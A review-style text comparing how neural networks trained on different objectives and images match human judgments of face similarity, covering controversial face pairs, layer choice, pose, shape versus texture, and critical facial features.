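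Low scores on controversial pairs also need careful interpretation. The search tends to remove pairs that all the networks order correctly, because those pairs can't distinguish the networks. A network therefore usually scores lower on controversial pairs than on ordinary faces, and Golan and colleagues recommend using these scores to compare models, not as an absolute measure of quality.

The utility function treats the six networks equally, since each serves as the stand-in with the same weight, but the face generator may give some of them an advantage. The inverse-rendering network learned to estimate the same coordinates that define the Basel faces, and Golan and colleagues acknowledge that this gave it favourable conditions. Guo and colleagues' StyleGAN3 faces remove that advantage, though they may favour networks trained on photographs.

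A seventh network added after the experiment could not be compared fairly with the original six on these face pairs. The search produced pairs on which those six disagree, so they can't all match people well. It did not constrain the seventh network in this way, so a fair comparison would need new faces from a search that includes all seven.

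## Six networks tested on 864 people: training, faces and layer

Guo and colleagues had 864 people judge 5,184 controversial and random pairs of faces to find out which kind of training brings a network's distances closest to human judgments. The best network and the best layer both depended on the type of face. Training on inverse rendering was among the best for Basel faces, but training to identify people in photographs worked better for photorealistic faces.

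### Training the six networks

All six networks have the VGG-16 architecture and take images of 128 × 128 pixels. They differ in their training tasks and training images.

| Network | Training images | Output | Performance on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-identity | About 3 million face photographs | Which of 8,631 people it is | 95.7% correct |
| Basel-identity | 3.13 million Basel images | Which of 8,631 artificial people it is | 99.95% correct |
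| Photo autoencoder | The same photographs as photo-identity | The image itself, redrawn from 500 numbers | Pixel error 0.038 (0.200 for an average image) |
| Basel autoencoder | The same images as inverse rendering | The image itself, redrawn from 500 numbers | Pixel error 0.036 (0.214 for an average image) |
| Inverse-rendering | 3.30 million Basel images | The 508 settings behind the image | Error 2.31 (6 for always guessing the average) |
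| Object classifier | ImageNet photographs | Which of 1,000 categories it is | 62.4% correct |

The 508 settings fall into six groups: 199 numbers for shape, 199 for texture, 100 for expression, 4 for pose, 3 for the intensity of the light and 3 for its direction. Training minimizes

L = Σ (1/d_g) Σ (ŷ − y)² / σ²

where the first sum runs over the groups, the second over the d_g numbers in a group, y is the true setting, ŷ is the network's estimate and σ² is the variance of that setting. Because the formula averages the errors within each group before adding up the groups, the 4 pose numbers count as much as the 199 shape numbers. Always guessing the average gives an error of 1 per group, or 6 in total. The network's error of 2.31 means that it captures a little over 60 percent of the variation, averaged over the groups. Half of the six groups describe pose and lighting, so the objective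 gives the network a strong reason to represent them.

Two pairs of networks are particularly useful for isolating the effect of the training objective, because both networks in each pair learned from the same images. The photo-identity network and the photo autoencoder shared a set of photographs, and the inverse-rendering network and the Basel autoencoder shared a set of Basel images. The Basel-identity network needed its own set, with 363 images of each artificial person in different poses, expressions and lighting. Every inverse-rendering image shows a new face, which makes it harder for the network to succeed by memorizing individuals.

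### Three kinds of faces

The experiment used frontal Basel faces, Basel faces in varying poses and StyleGAN3 faces. Each kind had 12 random and 12 controversial sets, for a total of 72, and 144 people judged each combination of face type and sampling method.

Guo and colleagues excluded another 253 people who failed at least one of three checks. One was a practice screen where people had to place a dog and a car as more different than an apple and an orange. The other two excluded people whose repeated arrangements didn't reliably agree with each other and people who finished in under eight minutes.

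In the pose-varied sets, the two heads in each pair faced directions 45 degrees apart. All six pairs on a screen had the same two angles. Each of the 12 screens had a different combination, from −39 and 6 degrees to −6 and 39 degrees, where 0 is a frontal view.

### Which networks matched people best

| Faces | Pairs | Leading networks | Gap to the noise ceiling in z, best to worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
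| Frontal Basel | Random | No significant differences | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| Frontal Basel | Controversial | Inverse-rendering, object classifier, photo autoencoder, photo-identity | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Pose-varied Basel | Random | Inverse-rendering, Basel-identity, photo autoencoder | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Pose-varied Basel | Controversial | Photo autoencoder, inverse-rendering | 0.47 to 0.79 |
| StyleGAN3 | Random | Photo-identity | 0.42 to 0.72 |
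| StyleGAN3 | Controversial | Object classifier, photo-identity | 0.52 to 0.84 |

Where the table lists several leaders, they did not differ significantly from one another. On random pose-varied faces, the object classifier did not perform significantly worse than the three leaders, but unlike them, it did not significantly outperform the Basel autoencoder.

The photo-identity network showed the biggest reversal between the two sets of faces. On pose-varied Basel faces, the inverse-rendering network beat it by 0.10 in z on random pairs and by 0.25 on controversial ones. On random StyleGAN3 pairs, the photo-identity network beat all five others, by 0.11 (the object classifier) to 0.30 (the Basel autoencoder). The object classifier caught up on controversial StyleGAN3 pairs, where its lead of 0.05 was not significant.

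The gaps on random pairs are informative because nobody selected those pairs to make the networks fail. Even the best network fell short of the ceiling by 0.50 in z on random pose-varied faces and by 0.42 on random StyleGAN3 faces. If every screen had the same score, a gap of 0.50 could mean a ρ of 0.50 for the network and 0.78 for the ceiling. Perfectly ordered screens can make the gap in z larger than these ρ values suggest. A gap can also grow without the network getting worse, because the ceiling rises when people agree more about the faces.

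Guo and colleagues then pooled all six conditions with equal weight. The object classifier, the photo-identity network and the inverse-rendering network performed best, at 0.44, 0.46 and 0.46 below the ceiling. They did not differ significantly from one another, and each did significantly better than the other three networks, although the photo autoencoder was only 0.03 behind the inverse-rendering network.

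The three-way tie depends on the mix of faces. Four of the six conditions use Basel faces, which suit the inverse-rendering network. If Basel and StyleGAN3 faces each counted for half, that network's average gap would be about 0.52, compared with 0.47 for both the photo-identity network and the object classifier. That difference is well outside the margin of error. No weighting is obviously correct, so the pooled result supports the claim that these networks have different strengths more than the claim that they match people equally well.

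### Separating the objective from the images

The next table compares networks that differ mainly in one respect. Each cell gives the difference in z, first on random pairs and then on controversial pairs. Positive numbers mean the first network in the row matched people better, and "ns" marks differences that were not significant.

| Comparison | Frontal Basel | Pose-varied Basel | StyleGAN3 |
|---|---|---|---|
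| Inverse rendering against autoencoding, both on Basel images | 0.03 (ns), 0.25 | 0.07, 0.31 | 0.12, −0.01 (ns) |
| Identification against autoencoding, both on photographs | −0.01 (ns), −0.01 (ns) | −0.09, −0.25 | 0.29, 0.27 |
| Photographs against Basel images, both for identification | 0.04 (ns), 0.09 | −0.10, −0.19 | 0.28, 0.15 |
| Photographs against Basel images, both for autoencoding | 0.05 (ns), 0.22 | 0.06, 0.32 | 0.01 (ns), −0.04 (ns) |

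Inverse rendering did better than autoencoding in four conditions and never did significantly worse. Both networks had seen the same Basel images, so familiarity with such faces can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence in the experiment that estimating the causes of an image produces more human-like distances than reconstructing it. On Basel faces, though, the inverse-rendering network had the advantage of having learned the coordinates behind the test faces. It had the same advantage when it succeeded in the brain-scanning pilot by Guo and colleagues, which also used Basel faces.

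For networks trained on photographs, identification training gave worse predictions of perceived dissimilarity than autoencoding on pose-varied Basel faces, but much better predictions on StyleGAN3 faces. Guo and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder has to represent low-level image details, which predict perceived dissimilarity poorly when images vary in many ways.

Some of the advantage of identification may come from ignoring the backgrounds of the StyleGAN3 images rather than from comparing faces as people do. Participants were told to ignore the backgrounds, but the networks received the whole image. An autoencoder must represent a background to redraw it, while an identification network can usually discard it. Repeating the analysis with the backgrounds masked would show how much of the advantage comes from this difference.

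Guo and colleagues conclude that natural photographs typically produce better matches than synthetic images, even when the test faces are synthetic. In the 12 comparisons in the bottom two rows of the table, photographs did significantly better in six and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other four. Both of the significantly worse results were for identification on pose-varied Basel faces. Photographs also gave the autoencoder no significant advantage on StyleGAN3 faces, where realistic training images might be expected to help most. The benefit of photographs therefore depends on the objective and the test.

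Even where photographs helped, the experiment can't show which of their features made the difference. Guo and colleagues mention realistic textures, complex lighting and features such as hair, but the photographs and the Basel images differ in all of these at once. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* describes experiments that systematically varied the faces in a network's training set and tested whether the network developed human-like effects, such as poorer recognition of faces of other races. A similar experiment could isolate the effect of each feature by adding hair or realistic lighting separately to the Basel images.

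The object classifier was trained to sort photographs into general categories, yet it did as well in the pooled analysis as the two leading face-trained networks. This makes it harder to explain the results by experience with faces. Guo and colleagues infer that much of what predicts perceived dissimilarity between faces is also useful for recognizing objects in general. On random StyleGAN3 faces, however, the photo-identity network beat the object classifier by 0.11, so training on faces may still help.

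### Why turned heads are hard for some networks

A network doesn't have to ignore pose to do well on the pose-varied pairs. Suppose that a layer's embedding is the sum of a part that depends on the person and a part that depends on the pose. For person a in pose p and person b in pose q, the squared distance is

|a − b|² + |p − q|² + 2(a − b) · (p − q)

The first term is the difference between the people. The second is the difference between the poses, which is the same for all six pairs on a screen and so can't change their order. The third can change the order, but it is zero if people and poses vary along perpendicular directions.

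Suppose the pose difference is 5 and three pairs of people differ by 1, −2 and 3 along a single axis, where the sign shows the direction of the difference.

| Pair | Difference between the people | Squared distance if pose has its own axis | Squared distance if pose shares the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1² + 5² = 26 | (1 + 5)² = 36 |
| B | −2 | 2² + 5² = 29 | (−2 + 5)² = 9 |
| C | 3 | 3² + 5² = 34 | (3 + 5)² = 64 |

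If the network represents pose and identity on separate axes, it orders the pairs correctly even though pose accounts for most of every distance. If they share an axis, pair B comes out as the most similar. Performance in this design therefore depends on whether the network keeps pose separate from identity. This may be why the inverse-rendering network and the photo autoencoder did well, since both have to represent pose to perform their tasks.

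The same design limits what we can learn about people. Guo and colleagues infer that people give little weight to viewpoint when they judge how similar faces are. But a 45-degree turn could make the faces in all six pairs on the screen look more different by a similar amount, which would leave the order of the pairs unchanged. A better test would mix pairs with small and large turns on one screen. The odd-one-out experiment in *Dynamic presentation in 3D modulates face similarity judgments*, which the researchers also cite, supports their inference more directly because pose explained little of the variance in people's choices.

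Guo and colleagues argue that face identification gave weak results on turned heads because identification networks rely on cues tied to a particular viewpoint and never become fully invariant to pose. They cite *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, in which Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) examined a 101-layer network trained to identify 58,020 people. Hill and colleagues rendered 1,400 images of 140 laser-scanned heads, using five viewpoints and two kinds of lighting, and recorded the network's 512 top-layer outputs for each image.

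A linear readout, a weighted sum of those numbers, estimated the viewpoint with an average error of only 6.34 degrees and identified the lighting correctly for 95 percent of the images. The network still separated the 140 people almost perfectly. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, each person's images formed a cluster, which split into smaller clusters for the two kinds of lighting, and the images in each smaller cluster were ordered by viewpoint. Identity affected the distances between images far more than viewpoint or lighting did.

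So identification networks retain information about pose, but Hill and colleagues' results don't imply that pose must spoil the networks' comparisons between people. Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025) report in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features, and identity face classification* that view invariance develops in networks together with the ability to classify identities.

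The Basel-identity network's results are also evidence that the training objective alone doesn't explain the differences between networks. On random pose-varied faces, its score differed from the inverse-rendering network's by only 0.001. On controversial ones, it came third, 0.06 behind the inverse-rendering network and 0.19 ahead of the photo-identity network. Learning to identify people can therefore work fairly well for turned heads if the training faces resemble the test faces.

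Another result from Hill and colleagues suggests why the mismatch might matter. They made the people more alike by moving each face towards the average. When the faces kept half or less of their original difference from the average, viewpoint and lighting again had a visible effect on the similarity between different people. The photo-identity network was trained on photographs of people who differ in hair, age and much else. Basel faces have no hair and come from a model of only 200 heads, so the network may represent them all as rather alike, leaving pose with more influence on the distances. This conjecture can be tested by measuring how much of the network's distance between Basel faces comes from identity and how much from pose.

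### The best layer changed with the faces

For frontal Basel faces, the middle convolutional layers matched human judgments best. They did worse on pose-varied faces, especially on controversial pairs, where the best layer was early in some networks and late in others. For StyleGAN3 faces, late layers matched human judgments best in the photo-identity network and the object classifier, the two networks that did well overall on those faces.

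The way networks respond to viewpoint may explain the trouble in the middle layers. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas*, a study of macaque brains, also describes a convolutional network's responses to images of 25 people, each seen from eight views. In the intermediate layers, images of different people in the same view produced similar responses, and most units responded selectively to a particular view. Such a layer can compare two frontal faces in detail, but when one head turns, many of the units responding to it change, and the comparison becomes less reliable.

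Late layers may have a more specific advantage. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports that units in the fully connected layers respond similarly to mirror-image views, such as left and right profiles, even in networks trained to recognize objects from images without faces. The explanation is that many objects are symmetric. Learning to tell them apart gives the middle layers responses that flip when the image flips. Later units that pool over a large part of the image then respond alike to both versions.

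In Guo and colleagues' pose-varied sets, the two heads turn towards each other. On two of the 12 screens, the angles are almost mirror images (−24 and 21 degrees on one, −21 and 24 on the other). On the two most lopsided screens, one head is 6 degrees from frontal and the other is turned by 39. If mirror symmetry helps the late layers, they should match people better on the two nearly symmetrical screens than on the two lopsided ones. Guo and colleagues have published the judgments and the networks' predictions, so other researchers could check this without collecting new data.

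Guo and colleagues conclude that no single layer of the tested networks corresponds to the space in which people judge similarity, because the best layer changes between conditions. This is reasonable, since a layer equivalent to the human space should match people well for every kind of face, and layer 8 matches them less well when heads turn. A direct test would strengthen the evidence, because the researchers' significance tests compare networks, not layers. Two layers with almost equal scores could swap places by chance, although large chance effects are unlikely because each condition averages over 144 people and 864 pairs.

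Their further suggestion, that people draw on both lower and higher levels of the visual hierarchy, is less certain. The layer that best matches people's judgments could change even if people always used one fixed representation that no layer contains. For example, people might always compare the 3D shapes of heads. In frontal views, a middle layer might track shape well because a wider jaw moves the same edges in every image. In turned views, those edges also move with the pose, so a late layer might track shape better.

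People might also use different information for different faces. Random Basel faces differ mostly in subtle combinations of shape and colouring. StyleGAN3 faces can differ in age, hair and many other visible properties, and people may sort them by those first. Similarly, judgments of the video clips of real people depended heavily on gender and age, and late-intermediate layers of face-trained networks matched those judgments best. If people change strategy in this way, the shift in the best-matching layer reflects their judgments as well as the network.

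If the explanation is a mixture of levels, a weighted combination of early and late layers, with the same weights for all three kinds of faces, should match people better than any single layer does. The weights would have to come from one group of face sets and the test from another.

### Why models came closer to the ceiling in 2022

In the 2022 experiment by Jozwik and colleagues, several models came close to the noise ceiling, and late convolutional layers matched people best. Four years later, similar networks fell clearly short of it for most kinds of faces, and middle layers were best for frontal faces. Much of the difference in scores probably comes from how much the faces differed from one another.

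Two random Basel faces lie about 28.2 units apart, the square root of 2 × 398. The squared distance has a standard deviation of 2√(2 × 398) = 56.4, so the distance has a standard deviation of about 56.4 / (2 × 28.2) = 1 unit. On a screen with six random pairs, the smallest and largest distances differ by only about 2.5 units on average.

| | 232 pairs in 2022 | Random Basel pairs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
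| Distances | 0 to 80 units | Mostly 26 to 30 units |
| Standard deviation | About 18 units | About 1 unit |

A model that captured only overall distance could therefore do very well in 2022 and badly on random pairs. In 2022, the geometry of a pair accounted for about 76 percent of the variance in the judgments and the particular faces for about 9 percent. If the 76 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of 18 units, the 9 percent corresponds to 18 × √(9/76), or about 6 units. Among random pairs, overall distance varies by 1 unit and the effect of the particular faces by 6, so on this rough calculation distance would explain about 3 percent of the repeatable variance, compared with almost 90 percent in 2022. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the relation between distance and judgment is steepest at moderate distances.

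Golan and colleagues' systematic set is close to a controlled test of this explanation. The kinds of networks, the image size and the scoring within screens were the same as in the 2026 experiment, but the distances ran from zero to 4 × √398 = 79.8 units. All six networks came close to a high ceiling on this set, so a wide range of distances is enough to produce that result, even with the newer methods.

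The range of distances can't explain everything, because the networks came closer to the ceiling on the random frontal pairs, which had a very narrow range, than in any other condition of the 2026 experiment. This may be because people disagree more about pairs that are almost equally different, which lowers the ceiling. The gaps were much larger for random pose-varied faces. Those pairs have the same distribution of Basel distances as the random frontal ones, so turning the heads must have made the networks' predictions worse relative to what people agree on.

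Nor does the range readily explain why the best layer for frontal faces moved from late to middle convolutional layers. Several other things changed between the two experiments:

- The images shrank from 224 to 128 pixels across. A unit in the tenth convolutional layer of VGG-16 depends on a patch 92 pixels wide. That is 41 percent of the width of the larger image but 72 percent of the smaller one. In the larger image, a unit has to be in the twelfth layer to cover a similar share (164 pixels, or 73 percent). If people's judgments depend on regions of a certain size relative to the face, and the faces fill a similar part of both images, smaller images would move the best layer earlier.
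- Jozwik and colleagues used ready-made versions of the photograph-trained networks. Guo and colleagues trained all six networks themselves, with different training images and settings.
- In 2022 a network could raise its score by predicting differences between screens. In 2026 it couldn't, because the researchers scored each screen separately. The 2026 screens also had no example pairs.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by running the 2026 networks, which are publicly available, on the 232 older pairs. If the middle layers still matched best, the range of distances would not have caused the shift.

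### One architecture and one network per objective

Guo and colleagues used a single architecture, VGG-16, so that differences in alignment would not come from the number or arrangement of the layers. The ranking may therefore not hold for other designs. They are especially interested in recurrent networks, which, unlike VGG-16, process an image repeatedly and could refine an early estimate of a face's shape.

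The comparison also includes only one version of each objective. An autoencoder with 50 numbers instead of 500, or an inverse-rendering network that gave less weight to lighting, might have scored differently. The researchers compared only one of the three copies of each network with people, so their margins of error don't include the variation between training runs. This variation matters most for small differences, such as the 0.03 between the third and fourth networks in the pooled analysis.

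*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) reports a more systematic study using natural images, in which a family of networks were trained with different architectures, training methods and types of data, then compared with recordings of human brain activity. A similar study of face judgments would show whether, for example, the advantage of photographs over Basel images also holds in a transformer.

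An inverse-rendering network would be hard to train on ordinary photographs, because its training requires the exact shape, texture and lighting behind every image, and photographs don't come with that information. Without a photograph-trained version to compare with the Basel-trained one, the network's poor match to human judgments on controversial StyleGAN3 faces could come from either its objective or its artificial training images. Training it on faces from a more realistic generator, and testing it on faces from a different one, would help separate these explanations.

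## Which differences count: face shape, texture and single features

A network's distances can correlate highly with people's judgments even if the network uses different facial information, because properties such as head shape and skin colouring tend to vary together. Changing one property at a time separates their effects. For example, if two heads have the same shape but different colouring, people who judged only by shape would report no difference, while a network that compared only colouring would give a large distance.

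High accuracy on a task doesn't show whether a network uses the same differences between faces as people do. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* describes an object-trained AlexNet that the researchers retrained to tell men's faces from women's, which it did with 89.3 percent accuracy. They then used reverse correlation, a method that collects answers to many randomly varied images to work out which parts of the image favor each answer. The resulting map for AlexNet had a correlation of −0.04 with the map for people.

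### How much a face resembles a colleague

Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, tested separately whether networks predict people's ratings and whether they use the same facial information as people to do so. Fourteen people at the University of Glasgow rated how much computer-generated faces resembled four of their colleagues. The generator, built from 357 scanned faces, has separate numbers for 3D shape and texture, as the BFM does.

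On each trial, a participant saw six random faces, picked the one most like a given colleague and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. Each participant did 1,800 trials per colleague. The random faces had the colleague's sex, age and ethnicity, so these categories couldn't produce a match, as they had with the video clips. The colleague's face was never shown, so participants compared the random faces with their memory of it.

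The researchers trained five networks with the same basic architecture on generated images of 2,004 people, including the four colleagues. They then predicted the ratings from a weighted sum of the activations in each network's most compressed layer. They fitted the weights separately for each participant and colleague on 1,600 trials and tested them on the other 200, repeating this until each of the nine blocks of 200 had been the test set once. They used the same method to predict the ratings directly from the generator's shape numbers and from its texture numbers.

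Two scores separate prediction from shared information. The first is mutual information, which measures how much a prediction x narrows down the actual rating y:

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The researchers divided predictions and ratings into three bins each, so mutual information runs from 0 bits for unrelated values to at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The second score, redundancy, is the part of this information that the prediction from 3D shape also provides on the same trials. A network that predicted the ratings from skin colour could have high mutual information but almost no redundancy with shape.

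The texture numbers did not predict the ratings, but the shape numbers did. Among the networks, only the two autoencoders matched the shape numbers. The table's third column gives the probability, under the researchers' statistical model, that a network predicts the ratings better than the shape numbers do. The last column shows how accurately a linear readout could recover a face's 3D shape from the network's embedding.

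| Network | What it learned to do | Probability of beating 3D shape | Recovery of 3D shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet | Place images of one person close together and other people further away | 0 | Worst |
| Identity classifier | Name the person | 0 | Intermediate |
| Multi-task classifier | Name the person and other properties, such as age, expression and pose | 0 | Intermediate |
| Autoencoder | Redraw the image | 0.65 | Among the best |
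| View-invariant autoencoder | Redraw the face as it looks from the front | 0.75 | Among the best |

Networks that predicted the ratings better had more redundancy with shape. Adding the shape numbers to either autoencoder's activations didn't improve the predictions, so the embeddings already contained the shape information useful for them. Daube and colleagues conclude that the view-invariant autoencoder was the most similar to people. They suggest that the triplet network and the identity classifier did worse because a few isolated features are enough to tell people apart, so training doesn't require them to represent the whole face. They also think that learning to classify several properties at once brought the multi-task classifier's embedding closer to the autoencoders'.

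A principal component analysis of the pixels, with 512 components and no neural network, predicted the ratings nearly as well as the autoencoders, which weakens that conclusion. All the rated faces looked straight ahead under the same light, so a wider jaw always changed the same pixels.

Two further tests separated the pixel model from the autoencoders. In the first, the researchers used reverse correlation to reconstruct the face each participant seemed to have in mind for each colleague, then did the same with each model's predicted choices. The view-invariant autoencoder's reconstructions were closest to the participants', and the probability that its average error was lower than the ordinary autoencoder's was 0.99. The participants' reconstructions were still closer to the colleagues' real faces than the network's were.

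In the second test, 12 other people identified the four colleagues in new images. These showed the head from the front or turned by 30 degrees, or showed the colleague altered to look 80 years old or the opposite sex. Of the image-based models, the view-invariant autoencoder came closest to people's accuracy, except on the aged faces, where the pixel model was slightly better. Without this test, the pixel model would have seemed to explain the ratings adequately, but it did badly on turned heads.

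Daube and colleagues also tried plain Euclidean distances in the embedding between each random face and the colleague's face, with no fitted weights, but these didn't predict the ratings. The autoencoder's embedding therefore contains the shape information that people use, but its distances don't weight that information as people do. This may explain why Guo, Schütt and colleagues, who used plain distances, found the reverse order on random pose-varied Basel faces, where the Basel-identity network did better than the Basel autoencoder. Plain distances include information that an autoencoder stores only to redraw the image, whose influence fitted weights can reduce.

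Separate weights for each participant also let the models capture individual habits. The networks predicted a participant's ratings better than other participants' ratings did, so people differed from one another in consistent ways. Comparing the networks with average judgments would have hidden these differences.

### Shape against texture in Basel faces

People may still use colouring even though texture failed in Daube et al.'s data, because matching the random faces to each colleague's age, sex and ethnicity had already removed some of the largest differences in skin. The 232 Basel pairs couldn't resolve the question either, because shape and texture contributed almost the same proportions to every distance.

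Strehle and Tong compared the importance of shape and texture using a task in which one alternative differs from the target in shape and the other in texture. Choosing the one that differs in texture means treating the shared shape as more important, which they call a shape bias. They took the network's choices from the final fully connected layer of Inception-ResNet-V1, a face recognition network. In half the trials, the alternatives faced 22.5 degrees away from the target's frontal view.

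| View of the alternatives | People choosing by shape | Network choosing by shape | Correlation between the two biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target | 70.1% | 60.4% | 0.51 |
| Turned by 22.5 degrees | 60.07% | 58.3% | 0.46 |

People and the network were biased in the same direction, but in the frontal view people's bias was about twice as large (20 points from an even split, against 10). The real gap could be larger, because people may sometimes guess, which pulls their measured figure toward 50 percent, while the network doesn't guess. For example, someone who chooses shape 75 percent of the time when not guessing, but guesses on a fifth of trials, would choose it on 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70 percent of trials overall. Turning the alternatives nearly removed the gap, mostly because people's bias fell.

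The percentages depend on the sizes of the changes. If the changes in texture were larger, both people and the network would choose by shape less often, and if they were large enough, the bias could reverse. Changes of the same number of standard deviations in shape and in texture may not look equally large, so "70 percent" isn't a general measure of how much shape matters. Comparing people with the network on the same faces avoids much of this problem. The correlations are weaker evidence, since any model whose distances grow with the size of a change would probably agree with people to some extent. Raw pixel distances for the same trios would be a useful baseline.

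Other experiments test shape by removing texture. In *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) report that networks fine-tuned on face photographs could barely recognize faces from geometry alone, but networks fine-tuned on textureless faces transferred readily to textured ones. Training networks on both identity and emotion with coloured, textured faces reduced their dependence on texture and made their mistakes more like people's. The study compares which identities or emotions networks and people confuse, so it doesn't show whether the networks' distances between faces match people's judgments of similarity.

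Training on objects seems to leave networks with a similar weakness. *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape* reports that people and marmosets could tell apart two faces defined only by geometry, despite changes in rotation, size, lighting and background. A ResNet-50 trained on objects scored 59 percent, where chance is 50 percent, but scored 92.5 percent on a similar task with objects.

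These failures are compatible with a shape bias in Basel faces. In a textured image, a change in shape also moves the edges of the lips and eyes, and a network can respond to those edges even if it cannot recover the shape from shading alone.

### Features that change who a face seems to be

Shape and texture are broad categories. Abudarham and Yovel (2016), in *Reverse engineering the face space*, looked for the individual features that make a face look like a particular person. They took photographs of 100 white men without glasses or facial hair, and had students score them on 20 features, such as lip thickness, jaw width and eye colour. After putting every feature on a common scale, they measured the distance between two faces x and y as

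D = Σ |xₖ − yₖ|

where k runs over the 20 features. On a similarity scale from 1 to 6, other students gave the ten closest pairs an average of 4.2 and the ten furthest pairs 1.76. The features therefore captured differences that people notice, at least between extremes.

The researchers then measured how well people could detect a difference in each feature, for example by judging which of two men had thicker lips. People were good at detecting differences in hair, lip thickness, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness, but poor at detecting differences in the distance between the eyes, the proportions of the face, mouth size and nose shape. The features people detected well also varied little between images of the same man, which makes them useful for recognizing him from another angle.

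To test whether those features determine identity, Abudarham and Yovel replaced features in the photographs with ones from other men. Replacing the features that people detect well changed the apparent identity more than replacing other features did, and the researchers call them critical features. Abudarham, Shkiller and Yovel (2019), in *Critical features for face recognition*, found that the same features matter for familiar faces. Participants recognized none of the celebrities after the researchers replaced four or five critical features.

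Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel (2021), in *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, gave such edited photographs to networks. For each of 25 men, they compared a reference photograph with four others:

- another photograph of the same man
- that second photograph with its non-critical features replaced
- the second photograph with its critical features replaced
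- a photograph of a different man.

People rated faces with changed critical features as no more similar to the reference face than a different man's face, but they rated faces with changed non-critical features as clearly more similar. Pixel distances didn't distinguish these three kinds of pairs, so the critical edits hadn't simply changed more of the image.

The last hidden layer of an Inception network trained to identify 1,000 people showed much the same pattern as people did, with a larger distance after a critical edit than after a non-critical one. The same network trained on objects distinguished less between the four kinds of pairs. The face-trained network's pattern still differed significantly from people's, but far less than the object-trained network's did (a partial η² of 0.17 against 0.74, where 0 means no difference in pattern). VGG-16's results were similar to Inception's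 under both kinds of training.

The researchers suggest only that the information a network uses correlates with the critical features, not that it measures lip thickness itself. Each edited face combined several changes, so we can't tell from the average distances whether the network and people gave the same weight to each one. For example, a network that relied mostly on hair might still order the four kinds of pairs correctly.

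### How the sensitivity develops

In the face-trained Inception network, the extra distance produced by critical edits grew gradually through the layers and was largest near the end. Across 17 layers, it correlated strongly with each layer's accuracy at matching faces (r = 0.98).

Abudarham and colleagues located the change more precisely by retraining only parts of the object network. When they retrained only the weights after the last convolutional block, accuracy at matching faces rose from 69.8 to 83.3 percent, but the distances still differed from those of the fully face-trained network. Retraining one more block raised accuracy to 95.7 percent and gave nearly the same distances as full face training. Most of the network can therefore keep its general-purpose object features and still acquire this sensitivity.

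The peak in late layers is compatible with the video-clip results, where the final layers of face-trained networks matched people worst, because the two experiments test different things. The edited photographs test whether a change turns one person into another, which is close to the task the final layers learn. The clips required the network to order many different people by how alike they look. Identification training does little to constrain that order, so a final layer can respond to the right features and still order strangers wrongly.

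Rosemblaum and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the layer. They made 64 training sets for VGG-16, combining 2 to 1,000 people with 1 to 300 images of each, and always measured the distances between faces in the last hidden layer. With few images, these distances resembled raw pixel distances and were no more sensitive to critical features than to others. Sensitivity to critical features grew as the researchers added both people and images per person. Accuracy at matching faces never exceeded 75 percent when the training set had fewer than ten people or fewer than five images of each.

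Across the 64 training sets, sensitivity to critical features accounted for 89 percent of the variance in accuracy and 86 percent of the variance in view invariance, which is how much closer together the network places two views of one man than two different men. Sensitivity to non-critical features accounted for 30 and 21 percent. Rosemblaum and colleagues infer that recognition, view invariance and sensitivity to critical features depend on similar information.

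Correlation alone is weak support for that, because any property that improves with training will correlate with any other. The same objection applies to the 0.98 correlation across layers. The inference is more plausible because sensitivity to non-critical features followed accuracy much less closely. A stronger test would prevent a network from using the critical features, for instance by randomly changing hair and eye colour between training images of the same person, and then measure how much accuracy and view invariance fall.

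### Moving the features instead of replacing them

Abudarham and Yovel list the distance between the eyes as a non-critical feature, but it is one of the spacings that configural models rely on. Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested how two face-trained networks respond to changes in spacing. Strehle and Tong describe the evidence on whether such networks are sensitive to face shape as mixed, citing this study and the 2019 work on critical features.

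The researchers edited photographs of 48 women. To change the spacing, they moved the eyes closer together or further apart, or moved the mouth up or down, until the change was just noticeable. To change a feature, they replaced the eyes or mouth with those of two other women. They then measured the cosine distance between opposite versions of a face, such as those with close-set and wide-set eyes.

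Spacing edits produced larger distances than feature edits in both networks, and the two networks' distances correlated at 0.92. The spacing edits also changed the pixels more, but the pixel changes don't seem to fully explain the result, because distances grew from the pixels to the network's embedding for spacing edits and stayed about the same for feature edits.

The result conflicts less with the work on critical features than it seems to. The effect of spacing was strongest when the mouth moved up or down, and the distance between nose and mouth isn't among Abudarham and Yovel's 20 features. Strehle and colleagues also left the hair and eyebrows unchanged, although both are critical features. The edits may also have differed in strength. When Abudarham and Yovel first tested edited faces, they chose replacement features as different as possible from the originals, while the eyes of two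 randomly assigned women may be quite similar.

The experiment also doesn't show a mismatch with people, because no one judged the edited faces. The configural models performed poorly on Basel pairs, which suggests that people don't compare faces mainly by spacing, but a network that responds strongly to spacing may use plenty of other information too. Strehle and colleagues call for a direct comparison of people and networks.

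### Which mismatches depend on the faces

The distinction between shape and texture doesn't match the distinction between critical and non-critical features. The last column below shows where the features would fall in a model such as the BFM.

| Feature | Effect of replacing it on identity | Place in a 3D face model |
|---|---|---|
| Lip thickness, eye shape | Critical | Shape |
| Eye colour, eyebrow thickness | Critical | Mostly texture |
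| Hair | Critical | Absent |
| Eye distance, face proportions, mouth size, nose shape | Non-critical | Shape |

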